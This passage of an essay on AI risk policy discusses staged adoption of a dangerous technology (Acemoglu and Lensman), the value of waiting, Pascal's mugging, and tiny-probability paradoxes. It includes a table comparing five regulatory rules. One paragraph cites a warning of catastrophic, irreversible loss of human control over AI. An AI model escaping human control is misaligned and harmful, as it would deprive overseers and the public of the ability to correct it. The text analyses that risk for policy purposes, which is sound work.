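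Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman developed a fuller model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In the model, businesses in many sectors can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one but might cause a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. People are unsure how dangerous the technology is and become more optimistic as time passes without a disaster. The best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

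Acemoglu and Lensman also found that people should sometimes adopt a technology more slowly if it is improving faster. A more powerful technology produces larger benefits but can also do more damage, and the possible damage can outweigh the extra benefits. Left alone, businesses adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the damage they might cause. A single tax or rule for every sector helps but usually isn't enough, because a disaster would do much more harm in some sectors than in others.

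This is a strong argument for allowing AI in low-risk uses before it controls, say, a power grid. It is a weaker argument about extinction, because years without serious harm from today's models reveal little about more capable ones. A pause is therefore worth more if researchers use it to find out whether they can control such models, and also if the danger is near and the harm would be permanent. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term."

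Waiting can be treated as an option within the cost-benefit test rather than an alternative to it. The example still uses ordinary expected values and only adds this option, which a choice between "now" and "never" leaves out. Mueller and Stewart had less reason to include waiting, because a government that overspends on airport security can cut the budget the next year.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

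*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI* (Gowers, 2026) suggests that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. That reduction is small but not absurdly so. The same calculation gives stranger results for much smaller reductions. A one-in-a-billion reduction would save about eight lives in expectation, worth $80 million at $10 million each, but nobody could ever tell whether a project had achieved it.

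If the possible loss has no upper limit, multiplying it by its probability can justify any amount of spending. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However little the man believes the promise, the stranger can offer a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

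Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that ignoring tiny probabilities, though simple, has unattractive consequences. Suppose someone who is certain to live one more happy year can swap this for a 99.9 percent chance of ten years, then swap again for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal, but after 10,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 22,000. Every theory of how to handle such gambles has at least one of three unattractive implications: that the person should make every swap, that they should refuse a swap that offers ten times as much life for a trivial increase in risk, or that a series of improvements can fail to lead to something better.

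Regulators can make most decisions about AI without solving the paradox, but each rule deals with it differently. The table applies five rules to the skeptical group's estimate and to a much smaller risk. The cost-benefit figures count only Americans alive today and apply only if the measure removes the whole risk.

| Rule | Yearly extinction risk of 1 in 64,000 | Yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10 million |
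|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit test | Spend up to $53 billion a year | Spend up to $340 million a year |
| Mueller and Stewart's limits, stricter version | Cut the risk by at least 36% | Leave it alone |
| Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million | Cut the risk by more than 99.9% | Cut the risk by 90% |
| Avoiding the worst case at any cost | Remove the risk completely | Remove the risk completely |
| Waiting for information | Wait if research would soon show how large the danger is | Wait only if the delay costs very little |

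The cost-benefit test gives sensible answers here because it counts a limited number of lives. If it included trillions of future people, it would be almost as extreme as a rule to avoid the worst case at any cost. A limit on individual risk has the opposite fault, since it treats a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone the same as a 1 in 10 million chance of killing one person.

On any of the median estimates, all five rules allow spending $1 billion a year on safety research that works reasonably well. Their results differ for measures that cost hundreds of billions. Better forecasts wouldn't settle all of this difference, because part of it is moral. In a cost-benefit test, gains to some people can make up for deaths among others, so a large enough economic boom could justify a 1 in 2,000 yearly risk to everyone. People who favor a risk limit think nobody should have to bear a risk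 that high without agreeing to it, however much richer the survivors would be.
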